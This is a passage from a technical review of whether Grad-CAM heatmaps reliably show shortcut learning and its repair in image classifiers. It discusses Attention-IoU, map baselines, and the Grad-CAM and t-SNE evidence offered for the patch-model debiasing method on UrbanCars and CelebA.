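| 50% | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |

As the link grew stronger, the score for the bird fell and the score for the background rose. Another architecture, EfficientNetV2-S, showed a very similar pattern across ten networks per version. This is much better evidence than a few selected pictures, because the researchers controlled the strength of the shortcut and averaged over many networks and a whole test set.

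They go further, however, and write that the fall in the bird score "almost exactly mirrors" the proportional fall in worst-group accuracy. Their own figures contradict this. The bird score fell by 42%, from 0.72 to 0.42, while worst-group accuracy fell by 74%, from 0.81 to 0.21. A proportional fall would have left the bird score at 0.19. The experiment does show that both fall as the shortcut gets stronger, but it gives no fixed rate for converting one into the other, so one can't infer from a 10% rise in the bird score how much a repair has reduced the shortcut.

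Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect standard for judging such a score, since Deng and colleagues found that a network that does well on it can still encode the bias attribute. A map score that agrees with worst-group accuracy could fail to detect this too.

### Attention-IoU on CelebA

For CelebA, Serianni and colleagues used portraits with outlines of the hair, nose, mouth and other parts, and trained networks to predict all 40 of the dataset's attributes. Across 17 attributes that belong to a particular part of the face, the mask score and worst-group accuracy were no longer strongly correlated. For instance, the networks recognised lipstick fairly well even in the worst group, but the maps for lipstick covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. The researchers suspect that the networks were using signs of gender, since lipstick is the attribute most strongly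 correlated with gender in this dataset.

The heatmap scores fit this suspicion. The lipstick map scored 0.94 against the gender map, the highest of any attribute, and the black hair map scored the lowest at 0.63. In general, the more closely an attribute's predictions followed those for gender, the more similar its map was to the gender map.

Eyeglasses were an exception. They are only weakly correlated with gender (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match), but their heatmap score was 0.86. The score alone could not show why, so the researchers trained separate gender classifiers on people with and without glasses. When everyone wore glasses, the map for gender moved from the eyes to the mouth. The researchers concluded that the networks had been using different features of the same area for the two tasks, and that the high score did not reflect a shortcut.

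Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with gender, at 0.34 and 0.37, but blond hair had the higher heatmap score, 0.72 against 0.65. When the researchers retrained the networks on subsets of the data with a weaker or stronger link to gender, the score for wavy hair closely tracked the strength of the link, but the score for blond hair did not change. They suggest that some unlabelled property connects blond hair with gender, and predict that debiasing methods that rebalance the data or improve group accuracy might not work well for blond hair.

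That prediction is hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. Group DRO and retraining the last layer on balanced groups both brought worst-group accuracy for blond hair above 88%. There may be an unlabelled property whose effect these methods also weaken. Alternatively, the score may be insensitive here because hair and face are adjacent and share cells on a coarse grid. If so, an unchanged map score after debiasing would not show that the repair had failed.

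### Baselines, repeated runs and the choice of images

A score means little unless we know what an uninformative map would get. If a map is equally bright everywhere, a region that covers a share *a* of the image also has a share *a* of the map's brightness. For the same map, the Attention-IoU formula gives 4/(3 + 1/*a*).

| Region | Share of the image | Share of an even map's brightness | Attention-IoU of an even map |
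|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird | 12% | 12% | 0.35 |
| Larger bird | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Background of the larger bird | 80% | 80% | 0.94 |
| Background of the small bird | 88% | 88% | 0.97 |

An even map gets a background score of 0.94 without any preference for the background, so that score does not by itself prove a shortcut. The bird score of 0.42 for the most biased networks is above the baseline for the small bird and below the one for the larger bird. Serianni and colleagues describe their measure as size-invariant because enlarging both maps together leaves the score unchanged, but the score still depends on how much of the image the region covers.

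An even map is the simplest baseline but not the most demanding. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that is always bright in the centre would also score well on birds. Comparing each map with the outline from a different image would reveal this. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* used random maps to calibrate its measure of similarity. Achara and colleagues use a trained network as the baseline. They measure how closely the audited network's map agrees with the map of a network trained to predict the sensitive attribute, after removing the part that a less biased network's map can account for.

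Repeated training runs matter because two networks with identical settings can produce different scores. On the usual version of Waterbirds, Alshami and colleagues found that the bird received 68.3% of the brightness for an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny network, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and 71.7% for one version of their own method, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If scores are normally distributed across runs, a comparison of one run of each would put the ordinary network ahead about a third of the time. A gain of three or four points is therefore very little evidence of improvement when a paper trains each network only once.

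The comparison should include enough bias-conflicting images, and the paper should report their scores separately. In a test set with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the images would show the usual pairing of bird and background, and they would dominate the average. Scores can differ considerably between groups. In the CelebA experiment, the similarity between the maps for moustache and gender was 0.94 for people labelled as not male and between 0.82 and 0.84 for those labelled as male.

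A successful repair changes the predicted class on bias-conflicting images, so the comparison depends on which class's map is shown. Suppose a repair corrects the prediction for the misclassified landbird over water from the earlier example. If the authors show only the predicted class each time, readers see the "waterbird" map before the repair and the "landbird" map after it, and the bright area moves from the water to the bird. But the "landbird" map was already bright only on the bird before the repair, so this shift would appear even if neither map had changed much. Showing the maps of both classes before and after the repair avoids the confusion.

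### Training the network to produce a better map

Some debiasing methods use heatmaps during training. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied objects that nearly always appear in photographs with something else. Their training set had 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. To find the most biased pairs, they divided a network's average predicted probability for an object when the other thing was present by the average when the other thing was absent, and chose the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

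They then added a penalty to the training objective. For every image that contains both members of a pair, it multiplies the class activation map for "skis" by the map for "person", cell by cell, and adds up the results. The penalty is zero if the maps have no bright cells in common. A network could achieve this by moving both maps to places where neither object is, so the researchers added a second penalty that keeps each map close to the one from an ordinary network trained beforehand. That ordinary network has the same shortcut, so its map for "skis" may already cover the person.

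Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method from scratch. With the published settings, the maps drifted far from the actual objects, as feared. They got their best results after making the second penalty ten times stronger, and their accuracy then came within half a point of the original.

Singh and colleagues show maps in which the retrained network highlights the skateboard instead of the person, but accuracy improved only slightly. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

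| Training method | Object without its usual context | Object with its usual context |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Penalty on overlapping maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Separate features for object and context | 28.8 | 66.0 |
| Ten times more weight on images without the context | 30.4 | 60.8 |

The method with separate features also comes from Singh and colleagues. It reserves half of the network's final features for learning from images without the usual context, and places no constraint on the maps. It did better than the map penalty both with and without the context. Giving more weight to the rare images helped most when the context was missing, but considerably reduced performance when it was present.

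If training rewards a certain kind of map, seeing that kind of map afterwards is weak evidence that the network relies less on the shortcut. A network penalized when its map for "skis" covers the person may have learned to ignore the person, or it may still use the person while its map stays on the skis. The second outcome is possible because each cell in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a cell over the skis can carry information about the person standing on them.

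Alshami and colleagues use a learned mask instead of a heatmap. At several stages of the network, a small added module selects which cells of the feature maps to keep and sets the others to zero, so the classifier uses only the cells that remain. The modules learn from image labels alone, without object outlines, although for datasets like Waterbirds the authors add a penalty that pushes the share of cells kept towards a target such as 25% or 35%. They argue that this makes the network interpretable by design, because the regions left visible directly cause the prediction.

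A cell that the mask sets to zero can't contribute to the score, which is a stronger guarantee than a dark area in an ordinary heatmap gives. But the remaining cells can still contain information about their surroundings. The module that selects the remaining cells also receives a summary of the whole image, so the shape of the mask could depend on the background.

The results on two versions of Waterbirds show how poorly Grad-CAM maps can track accuracy. In the table, "deep" and "shallow" indicate how far the masks reach towards the early layers, and the percentage is the target share of cells kept. The bird's share is the share of the Grad-CAM map's brightness that falls on the bird.

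| Network | Worst-group accuracy, 95% link | Bird's share, 95% link | Worst-group accuracy, 100% link | Bird's share, 100% link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% | 68.3% | 39.6% | 57.2% |
| with AIM, deep, 25% | 91.2% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 60.1% |
| with AIM, deep, 35% | 90.7% | 63.0% | 77.1% | 57.2% |
| with AIM, shallow, 25% | 92.7% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| with AIM, shallow, 35% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 78.1% | 68.5% |

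With deep masks and a target of 35%, worst-group accuracy on the 100% version almost doubled while the bird's share of the brightness stayed the same. On the 95% version, accuracy rose by nine points and the bird's share fell by five. The same settings improved accuracy on all six benchmarks that Alshami and colleagues report for this network, without increasing the object's share on any of them. Switching from deep to shallow masks on the 100% version raised the bird's share by eleven points but accuracy by only one, well within the variation between runs.

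Alshami and colleagues also asked people to compare the maps, and participants preferred the masked network's maps in 70.7% of cases. This shows that those maps look more sensible to people, but not that the network relies less on the background. On the 95% version, the researchers repeated the measurement with two other heatmap methods, and the bird's share rose with both, from 46% to 77% and from 31% to 52%. These methods still trace the score back through the masked features, so they aren't a fully independent check on what the masks do.

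## Patch models and the Grad-CAM evidence offered for them

A patch model repairs a classifier without retraining it, so there is no new version of the classifier to map. To support their method, Inference-Time Rule Eraser, Zhang and colleagues instead show Grad-CAM maps of the deployed model next to maps of its patch models and argue that the patch models have learned the deployed model's shortcuts. Their accuracy results are strong, but the maps add little to them. With two classes, a map computed from the deployed model's features can't show the repair.

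### UrbanCars

The maps come from UrbanCars, a dataset that Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to study classifiers with two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car in the center, with another object to its right. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is also either urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or country (a forest road, a field road), and the other object is either urban (a fireplug, a stop sign) or country (a cow, a horse).

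In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplementary material to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), so neither matches in only about 20 of them. The test set is balanced.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% with each group weighted by its share of the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 lower when only the object was, and 69.2 lower when both were. Repairs often reduced one shortcut and strengthened the other. One such method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to images that an early version of the network gets wrong. When that early version had trained for one pass through the data, the method cut the drop for unusual backgrounds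 to 8.1 points but raised the drop for unusual objects to 13.3. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

### The Bayesian argument

Zhang and colleagues justify subtracting the patch's output with Bayes' rule. If y is the class, x the image and b the bias attribute, then

p(y | x, b) ∝ p(x | y, b) × p(y | b).

The factor p(x | y, b) measures how well the image fits each class, given the background. The factor p(y | b) is how common each class is on that background. In UrbanCars, 95% of the cars on urban backgrounds are urban, so this factor favours "urban" by 19 to 1 whatever the car looks like. Dividing the model's probabilities by p(y | b) and rescaling them to add up to one removes this advantage. On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction.

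The result is exactly right only if the model's outputs are good estimates of the probabilities in the training data, and cars of each type look the same on a given background after deployment as they did in training. The correction also assumes that all classes are equally common for every value of the bias attribute. This is true of the UrbanCars test set but not of CelebA portraits, where blond hair is rarer among men than women. A corrected model could therefore do better on the average over groups but worse on a random sample of portraits.

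Zhang and colleagues estimate the biased response from the deployed model's own outputs because estimating p(y | b) from label counts would not be enough. A new image comes without a background label, and a network may give the background more weight than the training frequencies justify. If the network doubles the evidence from the background on a logarithmic scale, dividing by the true frequencies removes only half of the effect.

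### Estimating the biased response

Ideally, one would give the deployed model an image that contains the background but no information about the type of car. Such images are hard to make, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the model's response to them by averaging. They use a calibration set, a collection of images with labels for both the class and the bias attribute. For a country car on an urban background, the calculation goes as follows:

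1. Record the logarithm of the deployed model's output for this image.
2. Find the urban cars on urban backgrounds in the calibration set, and average the logarithms of the model's outputs for them.
3. Average the results of the first two steps.
4. Apply softmax to turn this average into probabilities.

The evidence from the two types of car should roughly cancel, while the evidence from the shared background remains. For k classes, the formula is

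q(x) = softmax( (1/k) [ log M(x) + Σᵢ mean log M(x′) ] ),

where M is the deployed model's output and i runs over the classes other than that of x. Each mean is taken over the calibration images x′ of class i that share the bias label of x. One equation in the paper prints the 1/k so that it applies only to the first term, but the derivation shows that it should cover the whole sum.

The approximation assumes that the midpoint between the features of an urban car and those of a country car resembles the features of an image with no recognisable car type. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that the late features of a network are roughly linear in this sense. Because the last layer is linear, averaging the features gives the same result as averaging the class scores. The logarithm of each output is the class score minus an amount that is the same for all classes. Subtracting this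 amount does not change the result of softmax, so the approximation can be computed from the outputs alone.

Suppose the deployed model assigns the country car on an urban background probabilities of 0.8 for "urban" and 0.2 for "country", or odds of 4 to 1, and assigns the urban cars on urban backgrounds 0.953 and 0.047, or about 20.25 to 1. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, √(4 × 20.25) = 9. The estimated biased response is 9 to 1, or probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

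However, the estimate also depends partly on the car, because the average includes the model's output for the image itself. If one country car looks unusually like a sedan and this moves the deployed model's output further towards "urban", the estimate shifts by half as much on the logarithmic scale. A patch trained on these estimates may therefore learn to use the car as well as the background.

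### Training the patch and subtracting its output

The averaging needs labels, which new images don't have. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the patch model to predict the estimate from the image alone, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their deployed model is usually a ResNet-34 and the patch a smaller ResNet-18. They reserve a sixth of the training data for calibration. In UrbanCars this is about 1,330 images, of which only about 33 show country cars on urban backgrounds. In one test, a calibration set of just 160 images was enough to reduce the bias by more than half.

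When a new image arrives, both networks process it. The corrected probability of class j is

Pⱼ = (Mⱼ / Gⱼ) / Σᵢ (Mᵢ / Gᵢ),

where G is the patch's output and i runs over all the classes. For the country car, the deployed model gives (0.8, 0.2) and a well-trained patch gives (0.9, 0.1). The ratios are 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 and 0.2/0.1 = 2, which rescale to about (0.31, 0.69), so the prediction changes from "urban" to "country". The urban cars in the example go from (0.953, 0.047) to about (0.69, 0.31) and remain correct.

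The correction works here only because the deployed model already gave the urban cars higher odds than the country car. If that model had given all cars on urban backgrounds the same output, the patched system would give (0.5, 0.5) for all of them, because an ideal patch can't add any information about the car.

For UrbanCars, Zhang and colleagues train one patch for the background and one for the object, then subtract the logarithms of both outputs. This is correct by Bayes' rule if the classes are equally common and the two shortcuts are independent within each class. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to meet both conditions. If the shortcuts always occurred together, as they might in ordinary photographs, subtracting both logarithms would remove the same evidence twice.

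### Accuracy results

The table shows how the two patches affected three deployed models. One was trained in the standard way, one was trained with adversarial debiasing, which adds a term to the training objective to reduce bias, and the third was trained to recognise the bias attributes too.

| Deployed model | Average over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
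| Standard | 77.27% | 28.05% | 32.07 | 28.01 |
| Standard, patched | 86.63% | 77.82% | 4.84 | 3.25 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 82.13% | 62.42% | 19.36 | 10.77 |
| Adversarial debiasing, patched | 86.44% | 76.56% | 4.70 | 3.12 |
| Deliberately biased | 75.26% | 17.62% | 33.67 | 38.45 |
| Deliberately biased, patched | 85.40% | 67.26% | 1.20 | 4.38 |

These figures are good evidence that the patched systems depend much less on the two shortcuts. The gaps shrank while average accuracy rose, so the patches did not simply lower accuracy on the easy groups. Of the three patched systems, the deliberately biased model had the smallest background gap but also the lowest worst-group accuracy, so the two measures again rank the systems differently.

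The gaps here are not comparable with Li and colleagues' gaps, which measure the drop when only one cue is unusual. Zhang and colleagues' measure also includes images in which both cues are unusual. By that measure, Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 would have gaps of about 37 and 33 points, similar to those of the standard model in the table. The ResNet-50's accuracy when both cues were unusual was 28.4%, almost the same as the table's 28.05%.

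On CelebA blond hair, a patch raised worst-group accuracy from 46.13% to 85.64%. Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with six other repairs, and theirs had the highest worst-group accuracy on all six image tasks. Some of the other methods may be able to score higher than they did in this comparison. For example, last-layer retraining reached 78.35% on blond hair, but it reached 88.3% in Kirichenko and colleagues' own tests with a different network.

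For UrbanCars, the paper gives results only with both patches in use. A simplified model in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) suggests that a single patch could make some groups worse. In this model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the score for the right class if it matches the car, and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. A cue that matches 95% of the time is worth log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Suppose the car itself is worth 2. If one such cue matches and another doesn't, they cancel and the score is 2. A patch that removes only the matching cue lowers the score to 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, so the model misclassifies the car.

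| Background | Object | No patch | Background patch only | Both patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2 |
| matches | does not match | 2 | −0.9 | 2 |
| does not match | matches | 2 | 4.9 | 2 |
| does not match | does not match | −3.8 | −0.9 | 2 |

A positive total means a correct prediction. In the second row, the matching background outweighs the misleading object when there is no patch. An ideal background patch removes this support, so the prediction becomes wrong. Alavi derives this effect for networks retrained on edited images, but ideal subtraction also produces it in this model. A map of the background patch would not reveal the problem, because the patch is working as intended.

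### The Grad-CAM figure

Zhang and colleagues' figure shows maps of the standard deployed model, the background patch and the object patch for some UrbanCars images. They report that the deployed model's maps cover the car but also extend to the background and to objects such as traffic signs, while each patch's maps are bright on the cue it was trained for. They conclude that the patch "accurately replicates the biases in the deployed model", and add that the figure confirms that the method removes bias without compromising accuracy.

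The conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* gives no overlap score for any of the maps, although it notes that the dataset comes with outlines of the car and the object. It includes no control and no map of the patched system, and neither the caption nor the discussion states which class the maps are for. The claim about accuracy has good support, but from the accuracy tables rather than the maps.

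A control would be particularly useful for the background patch. The car fits in a square half as wide as the image, and the object fits in one a quarter as wide. Together, these squares cover at most 31% of the image, so a map that was equally bright everywhere would have at least 69% of its brightness on the background.

A map concentrated on the object is more informative, because an even map would put at most about 6% of its brightness there. But the object is always to the right of the car, and its square is less than two cells wide on a 7 by 7 grid, so a map that was always bright on the right could look convincing without responding to the object at all. Comparing the maps with outlines from other images would reveal this, as it would for birds in the middle of a photograph.

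Another useful control would be a network trained only to recognise urban and country backgrounds, with no access to the deployed model. Its map would probably be bright on the background too, so this brightness alone can't show that a patch has copied anything from the deployed model. Replication is a claim about outputs, so one could test it by repeating the averaging on labelled images not used in the calibration and checking how closely the patch predicts the result. The accuracy gains suggest that the patches would do reasonably well on this test.

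### The t-SNE plots

Zhang and colleagues also show t-SNE plots of the three networks' features, in which images with similar features tend to appear close together. Images separate by combination of background and object in the deployed model's plot, by background in the background patch's plot, and by object in the object patch's plot.

The plots cover more images than a few heatmaps can, and they support the claim that each patch has learned to recognise its own cue. But the separation in the deployed model's plot doesn't show that the model relies on both cues for its decisions, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. Retraining only the last layer leaves the features unchanged, so the plot would be identical before and after such a repair, even if the repair worked perfectly. The plots also don't compare the patch's response with the deployed model's, and a network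 trained only on background labels should separate the images by background as well.

### Why the deployed model's map stays the same

One might hope to see the repair by computing a Grad-CAM map of the patched system's output from the deployed model's feature maps. The result is the same as before the repair. Let yᶜ be the deployed model's score for class c and Gᶜ the patch's probability for it. The patched system's score before softmax is

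sᶜ = yᶜ − log Gᶜ.

Grad-CAM needs the gradient of this score with respect to each number Aᵏᵢⱼ in the deployed model's feature maps:

∂sᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ = ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ − ∂log Gᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ = ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ − 0.

The last term is zero because the patch computes its output from the image, not from the deployed model's features. Changing one of those features while holding the image fixed does not affect the patch. The gradients are therefore the same with and without the patch. The feature maps are also the same because the deployed model's weights have not changed, so Grad-CAM produces the same map. This holds for any number of classes and regardless of how well the patch works.

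The gradient of the probability does change. With two classes, the deployed model's probabilities M₁ and M₂ and the patched system's probabilities P₁ and P₂ have the gradients

∂M₁/∂A = M₁M₂ (∂y₁/∂A − ∂y₂/∂A),

∂P₁/∂A = P₁P₂ (∂y₁/∂A − ∂y₂/∂A).

They differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every cell and channel. For the country car, M₁M₂ = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and P₁P₂ ≈ 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21. The patched system's map is about a third brighter everywhere, and rescaling removes the difference. The published heatmaps for a given class would therefore be identical, even though the prediction has changed from "urban" to "country". A figure showing only the predicted class's map would again suggest a change that hadn't happened.

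With three or more classes, the patch can change the rescaled probability map. The map compares the chosen class with each of the others and weights each comparison by the other class's probability, as in Cai's formula. Suppose "country" differs from "urban" only in the evidence on the background, and from a third class, "racing car", only in equally strong evidence on the car. If the patch changes the probabilities of "urban" and "racing car" from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.6, the bright area of the "country" map moves from the background to the car. The deployed model's features and scores have not changed, but the new map would make it look as if the model had been repaired internally.

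A map that shows the repair must include the patch's own features. If both networks end in global average pooling and a linear layer, as standard ResNets do, we can compute such a map by subtraction, because each network's log-odds for "urban" over "country" equal the sum of contributions from each location in the image, plus a constant. The table uses invented contributions for the country car and treats each constant as zero.

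| | Car | Background | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | −0.8 | +2.2 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Patch that uses the background | 0 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| Deployed model minus this patch | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Patch that uses the object | 0 | 0 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Deployed model minus this patch | −0.8 | +2.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |

Both patches give the corrected output of (0.31, 0.69) for this image. But the patch that uses the object only offsets the background's influence with an opposite influence from the object, so the output could be wrong again on an image with the same background and a different object. The subtraction has to use raw values, before the ReLU and rescaling, because rescaling would remove the relative strength of the two maps.

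Another approach is to change the background and measure how the patched system's output responds. UrbanCars suits this well because its images consist of separate layers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the background layer and leaves the car and the object unchanged.

### Who can draw which map

Zhang and colleagues designed their method partly for people who use a model but have no access to its parameters. Such a user can train a patch if the model returns a probability for every class and the user has a labelled calibration set. Grad-CAM requires a model's internal feature maps and gradients, so this user could map the patch, which they trained themselves, but not the deployed model. They therefore couldn't reproduce Zhang and colleagues' figure or compute the subtracted map. Zhang and colleagues could map both networks because they had trained the deployed models for their experiments.

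The deployed model's owner can draw every map, but can also retrain the last layer, which may make the patch unnecessary. The users with the most reason to want a patch therefore cannot produce the Grad-CAM evidence.

The repair by Vitry and colleagues also works on a frozen model. It needs no bias labels, but it uses gradients from inside the network. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains, but they trained their patch with bias labels.

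### Other methods that correct outputs

The latest version of Zhang and colleagues' paper dates from August 2024, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Correcting a model's outputs after training is an older idea, but most earlier methods need the bias attribute of each new case. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists twelve post-training methods from 2010 to 2021. Only one of them works with any kind of model without needing the attribute at test time. A patch model meets both conditions because it works from the image alone.

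*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the most similar method, a "fairness adjuster" that learns a correction and adds it to the predictions of an unchanged model. On three tabular datasets, it achieved nearly the same balance of fairness and accuracy as a model trained with adversarial debiasing. The adjuster learns whatever correction makes the combined predictions fair, without first estimating the original model's biased response. A similar correction might work well for images, but a Grad-CAM map of it would show only what the correction depends on.

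*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses a small ResNet-18 to control a subtraction, but during training. The network estimates how harmful or helpful each image's background is, on a scale from −1 to 1. The more harmful the background, the more of its score the method subtracts. Zhang and colleagues' method has no such control, so it always subtracts a patch's whole output.

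Some methods get the correction from the deployed model itself, without a second network. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs the model on each case twice, once unchanged and once with the protected attribute switched, and averages the two predictions. Switching the attribute is easy if it is a column in a table, but in a photograph it would require convincing editing.

*Causal-Ex* (2025), which detects brief facial expressions in video, masks most of the face, records the model's response to what is left, and subtracts this from the response to the full video. In UrbanCars, the equivalent would be to show the deployed model the scene without the car. This needs only the model's outputs, and because the biased response comes from the deployed model, no second network's map has to match. But the model never saw a scene without a car in training, so part of its response may come from the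 image being unfamiliar.

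## Whether matching maps show a shared shortcut

Whether two networks' maps match doesn't reliably show whether the networks share a shortcut. Networks with the same bias can produce very different maps, and networks that use different cues can produce the same map. Zhang and colleagues assumed otherwise when they took the resemblance between their patch models' maps and the deployed model's map as evidence that the patches had copied its biases.

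### Four cases

Two networks share a shortcut if their outputs depend on the same bias attribute. Their maps may or may not match whether or not they share a shortcut, so there are four possible cases.

| | Shortcut shared | Shortcut not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Maps match | Both networks rely on the water, and both maps are bright there | One network relies on the water and the other on the bird's feet, in the same cells |
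| Maps differ | Both networks rely on gender, one through the lips and one through the hair | One network relies on the water and the other on the bird's head |

Matching maps are meant to show the top left case, but the top right case can look identical because a coarse grid often puts a bird's feet and the water around them in the same cell. Two maps can also match because both are bright in the middle, where the subject usually is.

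Because the patched system subtracts the patch model's output, the patch model has to respond to the bias attribute in the same direction as the deployed model and by about the same amount. Rescaled maps don't show the amount. In the earlier example of a country car on an urban background, a patch of the right strength subtracts 2.2 from the deployed model's log-odds of 1.4 for "urban", which corrects the prediction. A patch a tenth as strong subtracts only 0.22 and leaves 1.18, so the system still predicts "urban" with a probability of 76%. Both patches take all their evidence from the background, and their rescaled maps are identical.

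A patch could have learned the reverse link, so that an urban background raises its score for "country". Subtracting its output would then strengthen the deployed model's bias, from 1.4 to 3.6. If a figure shows each network's map for its predicted class without naming the class, this patch's map would also match the deployed model's. The accuracy results, not the maps, rule this out for Zhang and colleagues' patches.

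### The same bias with different maps

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, compared the maps of five networks that should all have learned the same shortcut. The task was to tell young people from old people in the BFFHQ portraits, whose training set consists almost entirely of young women and old men. The networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and each trained for only 1,000 steps because networks tend to learn an easy bias attribute first.

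The researchers rescaled each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1, kept the area above 0.5, and measured how much of each facial part that area covered.

| Network | Hair | Eyebrows | Eyes | Nose | Lips | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 20% | 72% | 98% | 79% |
| 2 | 22% | 12% | 12% | 19% | 24% | 18% |
| 3 | 12% | 39% | 50% | 64% | 59% | 28% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 38% | 51% | 47% | 11% |
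| 5 | 37% | 74% | 60% | 37% | 18% | 7% |

If network 1 were a deployed model and network 5 its patched version, their maps would suggest that the patch had failed. Networks trained this way had similarly biased outputs. On average, a network gave the correct age group a probability of at least 0.99 for 84.5% of the training images that followed the usual link, but for only 24.5% of the bias-conflicting ones. Both figures had standard deviations of less than five percentage points.

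These are averages, so they don't show that the networks agreed on individual images. Lee and colleagues expected them to disagree, because a network that recognises women by their long hair and one that recognises them by their make-up will treat some portraits differently. Their debiasing method, BiasEnsemble, therefore uses a vote among five networks to identify bias-conflicting training images. It removes those images and trains a network on the rest. This network is more strongly biased, and it guides the training of the debiased model. The debiased model reached 75.1% on BFFHQ with five voters, 71.5% with one, and 69.2% without the removal step.

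The improvement fits the idea that each network captures only part of the bias. But voting also raised accuracy from 79.5% to 81.2% on a dataset of coloured digits, where the bias attribute is the digit's colour and has no separate parts for different networks to learn. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from averaging out errors. The paper also doesn't test whether each network's output depends on the facial parts its map highlights, or show how much the maps of five unbiased networks would vary.

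Different maps can still be a warning about a patch. Suppose a deployed model recognises gender from the lips and its patch recognises it from the hair. For a long-haired man without lipstick, the patch would subtract evidence for "young" that the deployed model did not add. The patch would make this prediction worse even though both networks share gender as a bias attribute.

### What distilled networks inherit

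In knowledge distillation, a student network, usually smaller, learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher. A patch model also learns from another network's outputs. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that students can learn to localise objects more like their teachers, even though they are not directly trained to. So a patch's map may well come to resemble the deployed model's as a by-product of learning from its outputs.

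The resemblance is incomplete, however. In *Good Teachers Explain* (2024), Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues note that students often match their teacher's accuracy without learning the same function. They added a training term that rewards explanations similar to the teacher's, which improved both the student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. Someone could train a patch the same way, but matching maps would then be weaker evidence, as with debiasing methods that use maps in training.

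Neither result shows whether students inherit a teacher's resistance to shortcuts. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested this in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, using ordinary training and eight debiasing methods. They trained networks of five sizes on two text tasks and two image tasks (Waterbirds and CelebA), then measured accuracy on ordinary test data and on harder data where the shortcut fails (for images, the worst-performing group). Students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. Averaged over tasks and networks, teacher and student accuracy differed by 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 points on the harder data.

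Distillation could also make a network perform worse than training it without a teacher. In the image experiments, the smallest networks lost 7.5 points of worst-group accuracy when distilled from the second-largest networks, but only 1.9 points when distilled from the largest. Distillation worked best when the teacher and student were similar in size. Balancing the training data helped most, reducing the average difference on the harder data from 7.3 to 5.4 points.

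On the text tasks, Cheng and colleagues also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer. When the teacher was large, they agreed less often on the harder data than on ordinary data, but with the smallest students they agreed more often on the harder data. The internal representations of student and teacher also diverged more on the harder data, mainly in the middle and late layers. The researchers did not compare heatmaps.

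These results are encouraging about the size of patch models, since Zhang and colleagues' patches were only somewhat smaller than their deployed models. But a patch learns to estimate the biased response instead of the deployed model's full output, so the results may not apply directly. If a patch exaggerated the bias, as many students did, subtracting its output would overcorrect. In the UrbanCars example, the deployed model gave urban cars on urban backgrounds log-odds of about 3. A patch that assigned 3 to the background instead of 2.2 would leave these cars at even odds, but its rescaled map would look the same as if it had assigned 2.2.

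### Comparing three models instead of two

Much of the overlap between two maps may come from the subject's position, and a third network can help remove it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR that does this with three networks of the same architecture:

- the audited model, which may have learned a shortcut,
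- a bias-attribute model, trained to predict the bias attribute itself, such as gender,
- a reference model, trained on the original task with data in which label and bias attribute are roughly unrelated.

The method asks whether the audited model's map resembles the bias-attribute model's map more than the reference model's map would lead one to expect. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a map for the predicted class of each model on every test image. Grad-CAM is the default.
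2. Divide each map into regions, usually with a regular grid, and average the values in each region.
3. Rank the regions within each image, with rank 1 for the brightest.
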